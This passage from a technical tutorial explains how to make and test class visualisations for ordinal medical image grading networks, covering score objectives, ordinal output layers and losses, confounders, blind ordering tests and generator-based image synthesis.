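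In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the problem on a real network, using heat maps rather than class images. They took VGG19, a standard image classifier, added up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every class score. This left the output probabilities unchanged, as well as the heat maps computed from them. But heat maps computed from the class scores now marked the top left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. A class image made by maximising one of the altered scores would presumably fill that corner with whatever activates the layer most, for every class.

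Training barely controls the shared part of the scores, so that part can matter even in a network nobody has tampered with. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the training error unchanged, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows again for a recent training method. The shared part depends mostly on the starting weights and on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) examines the sum of the weights that connect one feature to all the class scores. In idealised training with infinitely small steps, this sum never changes unless weight decay is used, which shrinks it towards zero.

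If the sum is zero in the five-grade example, the slopes must be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A flat middle grade is therefore realistic, so a weak or incoherent score image for grade 2 may only mean that grade 2 is in the middle. But weight decay shrinks the sum slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used in one experiment, plain gradient descent takes 100,000 steps to shrink the sum to 37% of its starting value. A medical network trained for 3,000 steps at these settings would keep 97% of it.

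Some of the shared part also reflects visible properties of the image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found that shifts common to all the scores reflect the image's contrast and sharpness, and that changing the brightness shifts the scores of an adversarially trained network. A score image may therefore gain or lose contrast for reasons unrelated to its grade.

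A reader would want the third score column in the table, because each image there shows a typical patient. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary networks may come close to this kind of score by accident. They read each score as the logarithm of a density, which describes how common an image is within the class, so maximising the score finds the most common kind of image. In their experiments, gradients became more structured when they trained a network to match this density to the real data. One such network's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Ordinary training doesn't require this match, so a reader can't assume that a particular classifier has it.

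### Maximising the log probability instead

Log probability does not depend on the shared part. By the gradient formula given earlier, its slope for grade *k* is *k* minus the expected grade, the average of the five grade numbers weighted by their current probabilities. The optimisation stops where the expected grade equals *k*.

For grade 2 this happens at s = 2, where the five probabilities are 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. No image can reach a grade 2 probability above 0.40, so a value this low does not mean that the optimisation failed. A program that stops only when the class probability passes 0.9 would never stop. Grade 1 peaks at s = 0.83, with a probability of 0.43, and grade 3 peaks at s = 3.17. These peaks lie slightly outside 1 and 3 because each of the two grades has more grades on one side than on the other.

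Grades 0 and 4 have no finite optimum because the expected grade is always above 0 and below 4, so the slope never reaches zero. The average grade 4 patient, at s = 4, gets a probability of 0.57 for that grade. Reaching 0.99 takes s = 8.1, about four standard deviations higher. The image for grade 4 therefore exaggerates severe disease, and the image for grade 0 exaggerates health, perhaps with a wider joint space than any real knee has. The degree of exaggeration depends on the penalty and the number of steps. When the five images are shown in a row, the changes from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 will look much larger than the others, even though the grades are evenly spaced.

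The position of the middle images also depends on how common each grade was in training. APTOS 2019, a public set of retinal photographs, has 1,805 images of grade 0, 370 of grade 1, 999 of grade 2, 193 of grade 3 and 295 of grade 4. Using these frequencies in the example adds a constant to each class score without changing how the patients in each grade look. The log-probability image for grade 1 moves from s = 0.83 to 1.23, and the probability of grade 1 there falls to 0.18. The ideal classifier now never chooses grade 1 or grade 3, because a more common neighbouring grade is always more probable.

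### Comparing neighbouring grades

The adjacent-grade contrast, the class score of one grade minus that of the grade below it, avoids several of these problems:

z_k − z_{k−1} = s − (k − ½)

Any term that all the scores share cancels out of the contrast. Grade frequencies add only a constant, so they don't change the slope or the direction. The contrast is zero where the two grades are equally probable, for example at s = 1.5 for grades 1 and 2.

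The contrast has a slope of 1 at every step. Maximising any of the four contrasts gives the same image, which is correct because the example contains only one kind of change. But the contrast doesn't indicate where to stop. The image that most strongly favours grade 2 over grade 1 is extremely severe, and the network classifies it as grade 4. One remedy is to start from an image of the lower grade and stop when the contrast reaches its value for average real images of the upper grade. In the example, this moves the image from s = k − 1, where the contrast is −½, to s = k, where it is ½.

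Heat maps provide some evidence that contrasts pick out what matters for a decision between similar classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated experiments that changed photographs very slightly along different gradients. Following the gradient of the target's score mainly raised that score, while using the gradient of the target's probability, or of its score minus its strongest rival's, raised the probability and the accuracy.

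Eriksson and colleagues also tested a network that classifies bird species, using photographs for which it gave substantial probability to two species. The score-based heat maps for the two species were much alike, while the probability-based ones were almost complementary. The researchers then kept only the regions marked in favour of the less probable species and blurred the rest. That species' average share of the two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with one kind of score-based heat map and to 0.76 with the probability-based version. Because these experiments started from real photographs, they don't show that a contrast image made from noise would be readable.

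### A sign that appears only at high grades

Real grades differ in more than one way. In the knee, sclerosis is absent from the definitions of the lower grades and enters at grade 3. Let *u* measure it, with an average of 0 in grades 0 to 2 and an average of 2 in grades 3 and 4. Again the variance is 1, and within a grade *u* does not depend on *s*. The scores for grades 3 and 4 then each gain 2u − 2, and the four contrasts are:

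- grade 1 minus grade 0: s − 0.5
- grade 2 minus grade 1: s − 1.5
- grade 3 minus grade 2: s + 2u − 4.5
- grade 4 minus grade 3: s − 3.5

Sclerosis appears in only one contrast, the step from grade 2 to grade 3, where it first occurs. The score images show it for both grade 3 and grade 4, as patients with those grades do. But subtracting 2u from every score would remove it from both images, and the images for grades 0 to 2 would instead show bone unusually free of sclerosis.

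The log-probability images are stranger. The best way to raise the probability of grade 3 is to combine a lot of sclerosis, which rules out grades 0 to 2, with little narrowing, which rules out grade 4. An average grade 3 knee, with s = 3 and u = 2, has a probability of 0.59 for that grade, while a knee with s = 1 and u = 5 has 0.92. For grade 2, the best combination is strong narrowing, which rules out grades 0 and 1, and an absence of sclerosis, which rules out grades 3 and 4. A knee with s = 4 and u = −3 has a probability of 0.92 for grade 2, compared with 0.54 for the average grade 2 knee.

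If a researcher put these two images side by side, the joint would seem to recover from grade 2 to grade 3, with narrowing falling from 4 to 1. The classifier is still ideal and has not learned that patients recover this way. Maximising a grade's log probability favours whatever separates that grade from the rest, and hardly any patient has the combination shown in either image. A penalty would make the images less extreme, but maximisation would still push them in the same directions.

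### Networks with one shared severity score

Some grading networks don't compute a separate score for each grade at all. *Robust Capped lp-Norm Support Vector Ordinal Regression* (2024) sorts methods for ordered labels into those that treat the task as ordinary classification or regression, those that split it into yes-or-no questions, and cumulative-link models. A cumulative-link model computes one severity score g(x) from the image and compares it with a rising series of thresholds θ_k:

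P(grade above k) = σ(g(x) − θ_k)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability of grade 2 is the probability of being above grade 1 minus the probability of being above grade 2. It peaks where g(x) is halfway between the two thresholds.

CORAL, a popular method of this kind for neural networks, splits five grades into four yes-or-no questions ("Is it above grade 0?", "Is it above grade 1?" and so on). The network uses the same weights for all four and changes only a constant. *DOSE* (Sahu, Hayashi and Nagahara, 2026) explains that this makes the answers consistent, so the network can't rate a knee as more likely to be above grade 2 than above grade 1. Ullah and Kim use CORAL in their knee-grading network.

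The gradient for every grade is then a multiple of the gradient of g(x), so each step from an image follows the same line, forwards for a higher grade and backwards for a lower one. In the limit of small steps, and without a penalty, a run from a healthy image towards grade 4 passes through the images for grades 1, 2 and 3. The path can turn, so sclerosis can appear late, but no grade has its own direction. The images therefore show a smooth progression even if the real disease takes several courses.

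The same applies to regression networks, which output the grade as a single number. Kondal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence Scale from Radiographs*, trained such a network and rounded its output to the nearest grade. Maximising the output gives only an image of extreme severity. To get a grade 2 image, a researcher would have to minimise the squared distance between the output and 2, and many images would minimise it equally well. The program stops at the first one it reaches, so the starting image has even more influence than usual.

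Current knee-grading networks use this design too. In *AGE-Net*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) predict a continuous severity and cut it at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. They say a clinical system must respect "the monotonic trajectory of disease progression across grades". Imposing the order may well improve the grading, but it means that an orderly row of images is no evidence that the network learned the order from the data. Sahu and colleagues go further and train without any grades, using only judgements of which of two images shows more severe disease. They cite a study in which experts agreed considerably better on such comparisons than on absolute categories. Their network places the grade boundaries on the severity axis after training, so its images have no grade-specific content.

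Other designs allow the steps between grades to differ. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025) describes OR-CNN, which is trained on the same yes-or-no questions as CORAL but has separate output weights for each. A researcher can make one image per question and compare them, but the network's answers may contradict each other. CORN avoids contradictions by estimating the probability that an image is above a grade, given that it has at least reached that grade, and multiplying these probabilities. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021), which introduced CORN, presents this as a way to get consistency without restricting what the network can express. In an ideal classifier with five grades, CORN's last output is exactly the contrast between grades 4 and 3. Each earlier output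 compares one grade with all the higher ones together.

### How real networks can depart from the example

In an ordinary deep classifier, the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of learned features. The difference between two grades' scores is therefore also a weighted sum of those features, and its weights are one grade's weights minus the other's. A researcher can compute these weight differences for each step between neighbouring grades before making any image, then measure the angle between consecutive steps. If the network has a single severity axis, the steps all point the same way and the cosine of the angle is 1. In the sclerosis example, the cosine between the step from grade 1 to 2 and the step from grade 2 to 3 is 0.45. This check takes seconds, but it is only a rough guide because learned features are often correlated.

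The cosine can even be negative. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) studies a pattern that appears late in training, once a large network fits all its training images. The features of each class's training images converge to a single point, and if the classes are equally common, these points end up equally far from one another. Grade 0 is then as far from grade 1 as from grade 4, so the distances no longer reflect the order of the grades. The cosine between consecutive contrasts is −0.5, so the step from 1 to 2 partly undoes the step from 0 to 1. A row of images from such a network could look like five unrelated classes even if every training label was correct. A network that stops training earlier may keep more of the order.

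Unequal variation within grades also changes the resulting image. Suppose healthy knees vary less than the rest, with a variance of ¼ for grade 0. The contrast between grades 1 and 0 is then 1.5s² + s plus a constant, which is lowest at s = −⅓ and rises in both directions. An optimisation that starts below that point keeps widening the joint space, and the contrast keeps rising, because the network has learned that grade 0 knees vary little and treats anything unusual as evidence against grade 0. The image would then show an abnormally wide joint space, when grade 1 should look narrower than grade 0.

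In a deep network, the gradient of the severity score *s* changes from image to image, so even grades on a single axis can produce different-looking images if their optimisation runs start or stop in different places. The score may also level off instead of rising indefinitely. If a severe grade has several alternative signs, as severe retinopathy does, each may raise the score on its own, and no single axis describes them all.

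### Cross-entropy and ordinal losses

The usual training error, or loss, for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Confusing grade 0 with grade 4 therefore adds as much to the loss as confusing it with grade 1. Even so, order in the images can be enough to order the scores. The ideal scores in the five-grade example minimise cross-entropy, and they are perfectly ordered because the images are.

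Ordinal losses add the order of the grades explicitly, and many keep the softmax output and change only the penalty. Class distance-weighted cross-entropy penalises an error more the further it is from the correct grade. Earth mover's distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the correct answer. Weighted kappa loss is based on a standard measure of agreement between readers. All three depend on the scores only through the probabilities, so the part of the scores shared by all grades remains arbitrary. These losses therefore don't make an image produced by maximising a raw score any more trustworthy.

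Another option is to soften the labels by assigning part of each one to the neighbouring grades, which changes the shape of the scores. If a grade 4 image counts as 90% grade 4 and 10% grade 3, the ideal contrast between those grades can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.2, however severe the image. The gradient shrinks as the contrast approaches that limit, but it still points towards more severe images.

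The gains in accuracy from ordinal losses are small. In *Clinically Aware Learning*, Litvinov, Ushakov and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on mammograms with cross-entropy and several ordinal losses, five times each. On a separate test set, earth mover's distance raised the average AUC from 0.831 to 0.848. The heat maps looked similar across losses. The study merged the mammogram categories into three classes and left out the borderline one, where an ordinal loss might have made the most difference.

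Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications*, compared seven losses on the five retinal grades in APTOS. Their own loss weights errors by a table of penalties. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of cross-entropy's in all three networks. The average penalty for errors, their main measure, was slightly lower than with cross-entropy in two networks and slightly higher in the third. In one network, a rival method that softens the labels did better than both.

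Kondal and colleagues report a far larger effect for regression. Their classifier correctly identified 1% of grade 1 knees and their regression network 74%, although grade 1 made up about a quarter of the data. But only 18% of the classifier's grade 4 predictions were correct, which suggests that it was poorly trained. The regression network also had an extra layer. The classifier's 1% matters for class images because optimisation will still produce an image for "grade 1" even if the network almost never chooses that grade.

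None of these studies compared class images from models trained with different losses. Going by the worked example, the output layer should affect the images more than the loss does. Replacing five separate scores with one shared score makes grade-specific images impossible, whereas changing the penalty on a softmax output mostly changes how steep the scores are.

### Which objective answers which question

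Each objective answers a different question, so a researcher needs to choose one before looking at any images.

| Question | Objective | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| What moves an image from one grade to the next? | Adjacent-grade contrast, stopped at the average value for real images of the upper grade | The same change at every step if the network has only one severity axis |
| Does one step involve signs that the next does not? | The contrast for the first step minus the contrast for the next | Nothing to optimise on a single axis, where this difference is always 1 |
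| What separates one grade from all the others? | Log probability | Caricatures for the end grades, possibly unrealistic combinations in between |
| What does the network treat as more severe overall? | Expected grade, or the shared severity score if the network has one | One direction, not one image per grade |
| What raises a grade's own score? | The class score minus the average of all five | A weak image for the middle grade, and no guarantee that the network would assign the image to that grade |

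The adjacent-grade contrast is the best choice for a row of images that readers will take as a progression. It doesn't depend on the arbitrary part that the class scores share or on how common the grades are, and the images can show a different change at each step. The raw class score is the worst choice for this purpose, even if its images are often the most recognisable.

Contrast images may be harder to recognise because the features two neighbouring grades share cancel out, so a contrast image for a knee may not contain a knee. Starting the optimisation from a real X-ray of the lower grade supplies the missing anatomy, and subtracting that X-ray from the result shows which parts changed.

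## How to read and test a sequence of grade images

Suppose a researcher uses the adjacent-grade contrast to make a row of five images, from grade 0 to grade 4. Each difference between neighbouring images is some evidence of how the network separates those two grades. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of difference and on what else rises with the grade in the training data.

### Patterns in a row of grades

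In the simplest pattern, the same sign becomes more pronounced with each grade. For example, the gap in the knee joint narrows a little at every grade, or a retina with a few haemorrhages at "moderate" has dozens at "severe". This suggests that the network places images on a single scale of severity, although some output layers produce this pattern regardless of what the network has learned. How the sign changes can still be informative. The definition of severe retinopathy uses the number of haemorrhages, so if they get larger along the row but not more numerous, the network may be responding to the total area of dark red.

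A new sign can also appear partway through the sequence. In the knee definitions, sclerosis first appears at grade 3, and in retinopathy, new vessels distinguish the proliferative grade from all lower grades. If whitened bone first appears between the grade 2 and grade 3 images, the network probably has a feature for sclerosis that matters mainly for telling those two grades apart, unless it computes only one shared severity score.

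Sometimes one sign disappears and another appears from one grade's image to the next. The image for "mild" might contain small red dots, and the image for "moderate" only larger haemorrhages. In real eyes the earlier signs often remain. *The SUSTech-SYSU dataset for automated exudate detection and diabetic retinopathy grading* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of severe retinopathy with microaneurysms, hard exudates, cotton wool spots and haemorrhages. The missing dots therefore probably mean only that dots don't help to separate moderate from mild, since a contrast between two grades leaves out whatever they share.

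But a replacement can also be real. Doctors treat advanced retinopathy by burning small spots of the retina with a laser, which leaves pale or grey scars. British screening guidance has separate categories for active proliferative disease and for disease that is stable after laser treatment, and *Segmentation of Laser Marks of Diabetic Retinopathy in the Fundus Photographs* explains that the scars help to tell them apart. If a dataset merges the two categories, scars could replace new vessels in the image for grade 4 because the network has learned to recognise the treatment.

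Two neighbouring images may look the same because the network can't separate the grades, which is easy to check from its errors on real images. If it separates them well, the recipe has probably erased the sign, or the sign is too small for readers to notice. In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a retinal grading network on photographs 1,024 pixels on a side, but still left eyes with mild disease out of the part of training that contrasts diseased eyes with healthy ones, because the network's internal maps might be too coarse to resolve microaneurysms.

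The most puzzling pattern is a reversal, in which a sign becomes weaker at a higher grade. Even an ideal classifier can produce a reversal if the researcher maximises log probabilities, as in the sclerosis example. Labels can also cause one. Lin and colleagues show photographs of two patients whose disease was originally severe or proliferative, but whose remaining lesions after laser treatment fit the moderate grade. If graders label such patients by their history, the images for the highest grades could contain fewer haemorrhages than the image for a lower grade. Lin and colleagues avoided this by putting their 68 photographs with laser marks in a separate category.

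### Neighbouring counts that a network could not separate

Bacterial colonies provide a simple case of neighbouring classes that look alike, because the ordered label is just the number of colonies. Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, studied MicrobiaNet, a network that assigns a clump of colonies on a culture plate to a class from one to six, with a seventh class for dust and bubbles. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns an image to that class.

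| Colonies in the clump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Most errors fell on neighbouring counts. In a map of the network's last-layer outputs, the clumps of three to six colonies almost formed a single cluster. The recovery at six is probably because six is at the end of the scale and has only one neighbour. The number of examples doesn't explain it, because the data contained about as many fives as sixes.

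Zheng and colleagues then merged classes three to six into one and retrained the network, which reached an overall F1 score of 0.92. Merging the original network's answers in the same way, without retraining, gave 0.91, so the original network had already been separating "three or more" from the rest nearly as well as the retrained one. Balancing the classes lowered the overall score from 0.82 to 0.76, though it also meant discarding about three quarters of the training images.

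Class images for four and five colonies from this network would presumably look much the same, and that would accurately reflect what the network learned. However, Zheng and colleagues optimised images for a few filters inside the network, not for classes, using random starts and eight images per filter. Most of the results were plain textures, and one filter in the last convolutional layer seemed to respond to red blobs. They concluded that feature visualisation offered little insight when the differences between classes are subtle. That may be true, but results from a few internal filters are weak evidence about images that maximise a class score or a contrast between two counts.

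### Why a progression can mislead

Even a clean progression may show only features that correlate with the grade, such as image quality. In *Deep learning for quality assessment of optical coherence tomography angiography images*, a study of scans that map the small vessels of the retina, patients with proliferative disease supplied 18.8% of the high-quality images and 38.8% of the low-quality ones. A network could learn from such data that blur indicates severe disease, and its grade images would then get blurrier along the row. Blur is hard to separate from the disease because the disease causes some of it. Lin and colleagues describe proliferative eyes in which large haemorrhages and exudates blur the photograph so much that the optic disc, normally a bright landmark, becomes less prominent.

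A patient's age affects image quality as well as health. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covers an American screening programme that photographed nearly 54,000 people. Of those under 50, 6.8% had images that graders could not use, compared with 31.8% of those aged 70 or over. Networks can also learn personal attributes they were not trained to predict. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites work that recovered demographic attributes from networks' internal representations of medical scans. Arthritis becomes more common with age, so a row of knee images that look steadily older may show ageing as much as arthritis.

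Scanners can differ even within one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable chest X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common in one department than in the other, so these differences between the images helped to predict the label. Something similar could happen with knee images if the worst knees came mostly from a surgical clinic with its own machine.

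Knee X-rays have further problems of this kind. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns about implants, which can be a proxy for earlier disease or surgery, and about projection distortions that correlate with the severity of pain. For example, if a patient can't straighten a painful knee, the beam may pass through it at a different angle and change the apparent width of the gap.

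A researcher can check for all of these before making any images by tabulating age, scanner, hospital, image quality and treatment for each grade. If one of them varies with the grade, the best remedy is to retrain the network on patients matched for it and generate the row of images again. Matching discards some data, and matching for blur may also remove real signs of proliferative disease.

Even with perfect matching, the grades come from different patients, so the row does not show how the disease progresses in any one patient. Suppose half of all patients lose cartilage first and grow bony spurs later, while the other half grow the spurs first. A row in which both signs increase together would show a course that no patient follows. Some grading methods nevertheless treat the grades as steps in time. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Ordinal Diffusion Regularization for Progression-Aware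 Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, assume that retinopathy is effectively irreversible. During training they link similar photographs into chains and penalise the network when predicted severity falls along a chain. This improved grading on all four of their datasets, but the method does not require the linked photographs to show the same eye. An eye's visible grade can also fall after treatment, as it did in the patients Lin and colleagues describe.

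Researchers need repeated images of the same people to learn about change over time, and a row of class images cannot replace them. Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026) had repeated images for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early. In *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, they compared the change in a network's severity score between two visits with the change in experts' ratings.

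### Severity order from unordered labels

A network can learn the order of the grades without being told it. Eulenberg, Köhler and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Reconstructing cell cycle and disease progression using deep learning*. They used 30,000 retinal photographs labelled "healthy", "mild", "medium" or "severe", and trained an ordinary classifier that treated the labels as unordered categories. They then mapped the last-layer activations for 8,000 validation photographs with t-SNE, a method that places images with similar activations close together. The four states lay in order of severity, and only neighbouring states overlapped.

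Their other example is more convincing because it includes a finer measurement than the labels. A network trained on 32,266 images of dividing cells arranged them along a long cylinder, in the correct order of the cell cycle. Within the three stages between divisions, the cells' DNA content also matched their position along the cylinder. The network received only unstained views of the cells, although Eulenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a little of the fluorescent signal may have leaked into these views.

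These results support the idea that an ordinary classifier's grade images could reflect a severity order that the network found in the data. Eulenberg and colleagues state the main condition, that neighbouring stages must look more alike than distant ones. They also point out a sparse strip between the healthy and mild retinas, which they take to mean that healthy eyes overlap less with mild disease than the diseased states overlap with one another. With no overlap, the healthy eyes would have formed a separate cluster, as typically happens when the data do not come from a continuous process.

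The retinal map has no counterpart to the DNA measurement, so it can't show which property the network used to order the eyes. Age or blur could produce the same arrangement if they rose with severity. Part of the order may also have come from the labels, because human graders mostly confuse neighbouring grades, and a network that learns from their labels will tend to give similar activations to the grades they mixed up.

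Other networks have produced less orderly maps. When Chen and colleagues mapped the features of their baseline vision transformer, the retinal grades formed fragmented, tangled clusters. Their method gave a continuous band from healthy to advanced disease, but they had trained it to do so. Whether a particular network has learned the order therefore needs testing.

### Ordering the images blind

The test starts with a written interpretation of the row, such as "sclerosis first appears between grades 2 and 3". Without one, almost any result can seem to fit. A colleague then removes the grade labels, shuffles the five images and gives them to readers who know the disease but have not seen the row.

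Five images can be ordered in 120 ways, so a reader who guesses has a 1 in 120 chance of getting the order completely right and a 1 in 24 chance of making at most one mistake, a swap between two neighbours. These odds apply to a row that the researcher chose in advance. If someone makes twenty rows with no visible order and a reader guesses the order of each, the chance that at least one guess is perfect is about 15%.

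Researchers can't multiply the odds across readers, because all the readers see the same images. If contrast happens to increase along the row, everyone may sort by contrast. The researcher should therefore give all five images the same overall contrast and ask readers which feature they used. A row fails this step if readers do no better than chance. It also fails if they find the right order from another feature, such as blur, and nobody mentions sclerosis.

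Showing the images two at a time and asking which looks more severe may work better. Five images make only ten pairs, and if answers split evenly on a pair, there is no visible step between those two images. Al-Roubaie (2026) tried this with real photographs in *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment*. A junior clinician graded 90 retinas directly and compared 3,000 pairs, doing both tasks twice. When grading directly, the clinician labelled all ten healthy eyes as diseased both times, while the comparisons identified eight of them as healthy in the first round and all ten in the second. This is slim evidence because it comes from one reader and ten healthy eyes, and the study didn't report how well the comparisons separated the higher grades.

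### Scoring each image for every grade

Next, the researcher gives each image back to the network and records the probabilities of all five grades. The expected grade, a convenient summary of these probabilities, should rise along the row and be roughly the same for each image as for real images of its grade. The image for a middle grade needn't get a high probability for that grade, as the five-grade example showed.

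In the same example, a row can pass the blind ordering but fail this test. After 40 steps of raising the raw class scores, the five images had severities of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, so readers would immediately put them in the right order. But the network's expected grades are 0.5, 3.5, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.0, and it assigns all but the first image to grade 4. The row contains one healthy image and four of extreme disease, so it shows nothing about grades 1 to 3.

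Testing the images on the network that made them is partly circular, because the optimisation raised that network's scores. Scores from a separately trained network are more informative, and Hoebel and colleagues' results suggest using one whose training takes the order of the grades into account. They computed continuous severity scores for real images, including expected grades from ordinary classifiers, and compared them with experts' severity rankings of 100 knees and 100 retinas. Scores from networks trained as ordinal classifiers or regressors matched the experts' rankings more closely than those from ordinary classifiers.

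The result of this step counts against the reading if the expected grade stays flat or falls where the reading predicts a change. If only the original network recognises the progression, the progression is probably peculiar to that network.

### Repeating the row

Repeating the visualisation with new starting images and retrained networks shows whether a sign depends on where the optimisation began or on randomness in training. A researcher might decide in advance to use five starting images and five retrained networks, which gives 25 rows. The rows are not independent evidence, because each network produces five of them. If sclerosis appears from every start in two networks and never in the other three, it appears in 40% of the rows but is a feature of only those two networks.

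Retraining a network can greatly change how well it recognises individual grades, even when its overall performance hardly changes. Zheng and colleagues trained MicrobiaNet on five different splits of the same data, and the overall F1 score stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. In the four splits with the clearest class-by-class figures, however, the share of five-colony clumps that the network recognised ranged from 14% to 31%. For six-colony clumps, it was 61% to 67% in three of those splits and 32% in the other. Images of the same grade could easily differ from one of these networks to another.

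The reading fails if the sign appears in only a few starts or networks, or if it appears just as often in rows from copies of the network trained on shuffled labels. Reading images of severe retinopathy takes more care, because beaded veins from one start and haemorrhages from another may both be genuine.

Agreement between retrained networks doesn't rule out a confounder, because they all learned from the same data. Any network trained on the hospital X-rays used by Zech and colleagues could have exploited the same inverted images and the same text.

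### Changing the sign in real images

All the evidence so far has come from artificial images, so the last step is to add or remove the suspected sign in real images and measure how much the predicted grade changes.

Irfan and colleagues' experiment with their knee-grading system, Knee-xRAI, is a good example to follow. The system first measures the joint space, osteophytes and sclerosis, and summarises them in 50 numbers. A final network combines these with its own analysis of the whole X-ray to predict the grade. Without retraining the network, Irfan and colleagues set the 22 joint-space numbers to zero. The share of grade 3 knees that it graded correctly fell from 76% to 19%, and for grade 4 it fell from 88% to 0%. The lower grades were unaffected. One would expect this pattern if the high grades depend mainly on joint-space narrowing.

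They also shuffled the joint-space numbers among the knees at random, which is a rough version of adding a sign. This moved 9% of the healthy knees to grade 3, although most of them presumably received measurements from knees with little narrowing. Shuffling the osteophyte or sclerosis numbers barely changed the overall agreement with the true grades.

However, the experiment removed measurements and left the X-ray intact. The network still received an image of the closed joint, yet it no longer gave any of those knees grade 4. This shows that the network relied heavily on the measurements when it had them, but not that a network given only the image would rely on the gap. Irfan and colleagues had also standardised the measurements, so a zero probably stood for an average knee rather than for missing information.

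The small effect of osteophytes also calls for caution. Irfan and colleagues regard the dominance of joint space as a match with the clinical scale, but definite osteophytes define grade 2. Either the network's grading doesn't follow that definition, or the network gets its information about osteophytes from the X-ray itself. The system's own osteophyte measurements were also poor, with an average agreement with experts of 0.38, so removing them can't show that osteophytes are unimportant.

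For a network that works only from images, the researcher has to edit the pictures. The table lists an edit for each pattern.

| Reading of the row | Edit to real images | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap narrows at every grade | Narrow or widen the gap in several small steps | The expected grade doesn't follow, or jumps once and then stays flat |
| Sclerosis is new at grade 3 | Whiten the bone under the cartilage in grade 2 knees | The contrast between grades 3 and 2 hardly moves, or the one between grades 2 and 1 moves as much |
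| Laser scars replace new vessels at grade 4 | Add scars and remove vessels, separately and together | Scars alone don't raise the probability of grade 4 |
| The network doesn't separate grades 0 and 1 | Add a few microaneurysms to healthy eyes | The probability of grade 1 rises clearly |
| Haemorrhages decrease from grade 3 to 4 | Remove some haemorrhages from grade 3 eyes | The probability of grade 4 falls |

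Each edit needs a control, because the editing itself can change the grade. Painting over a haemorrhage, for example, also smooths the retina around it. Zhang and colleagues measured how image quality affects grading in three collections of retinal photographs. For a network trained in the ordinary way, a standard measure of agreement with the true grades (1 is perfect) fell from 0.648 to 0.595 under blur and to 0.583 under noise. A fair control applies the same smoothing to a patch of equal size without a lesion. Only the difference between the two changes in grade is evidence about haemorrhages.

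Zhang and colleagues used a control of this kind on their own network, which calculates the grade from 14 numbers, each measuring how strongly one learned lesion pattern is present. They set the numbers to zero one at a time. Agreement fell to zero after seven numbers when they started with those that contributed most to the grade, but fell much more slowly when they used a random order.

Masking a whole region is too crude for this step because it removes every feature there. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts when it masked parts of chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy figures showed no sign of shortcuts, but the network may still have used the wrong feature in the right region. Widening the joint gap without changing the bone texture is a more specific test than masking the whole joint.

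Suspected confounders are worth testing in the same way. A researcher can blur images of healthy eyes to the level typical of grade 4, or paste laser scars into images of eyes that were never treated. If the pasted scars raise the predicted grade, but removing new vessels from images of untreated proliferative eyes leaves it unchanged, the network is recognising the treatment and missing the patients who still need it. This would be true even if the sequence of grade images was in perfect order and every retrained network reproduced it.

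## Using image generators for realistic class images and grade-by-grade changes

Adding or removing a sign by hand in real images is slow and can leave traces of its own. An image generator can do the drawing instead. This is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, or a line of text into a realistic picture. To make a class image with one, a program searches for a good code and leaves the weights of both the generator and the classifier unchanged. If G(z) is the picture that the generator draws from code *z*, the objective becomes

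J(z) = S_c(G(z)) − λR(z)

The optimisation loop works as it does for pixels, except that backpropagation continues through the image to the generator's input code. The generator produces every candidate image, so static rarely appears. But the generator learned from real images, not from the classifier, so parts of the image may have no effect on the class score.

### Searching a generator's codes

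Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that reconstructs photographs from the late-layer activations of CaffeNet, a classifier with 1,000 classes. The generator was trained to match each photograph's pixels, reproduce its features, and produce pictures that a second network, trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, would classify as real. This adversarial training is the idea behind generative adversarial networks, or GANs. The researchers also kept each activation given to the generator within the range typical of real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

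The results look almost real. The image for "table lamp", for example, shows a single lamp with a shade and a base. However, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its target and how recognisable it was. The images were also best when the classifier under study was CaffeNet itself. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a ResNet, two newer designs. Comparing two classifiers through the same generator may therefore measure how well each one suits the generator.

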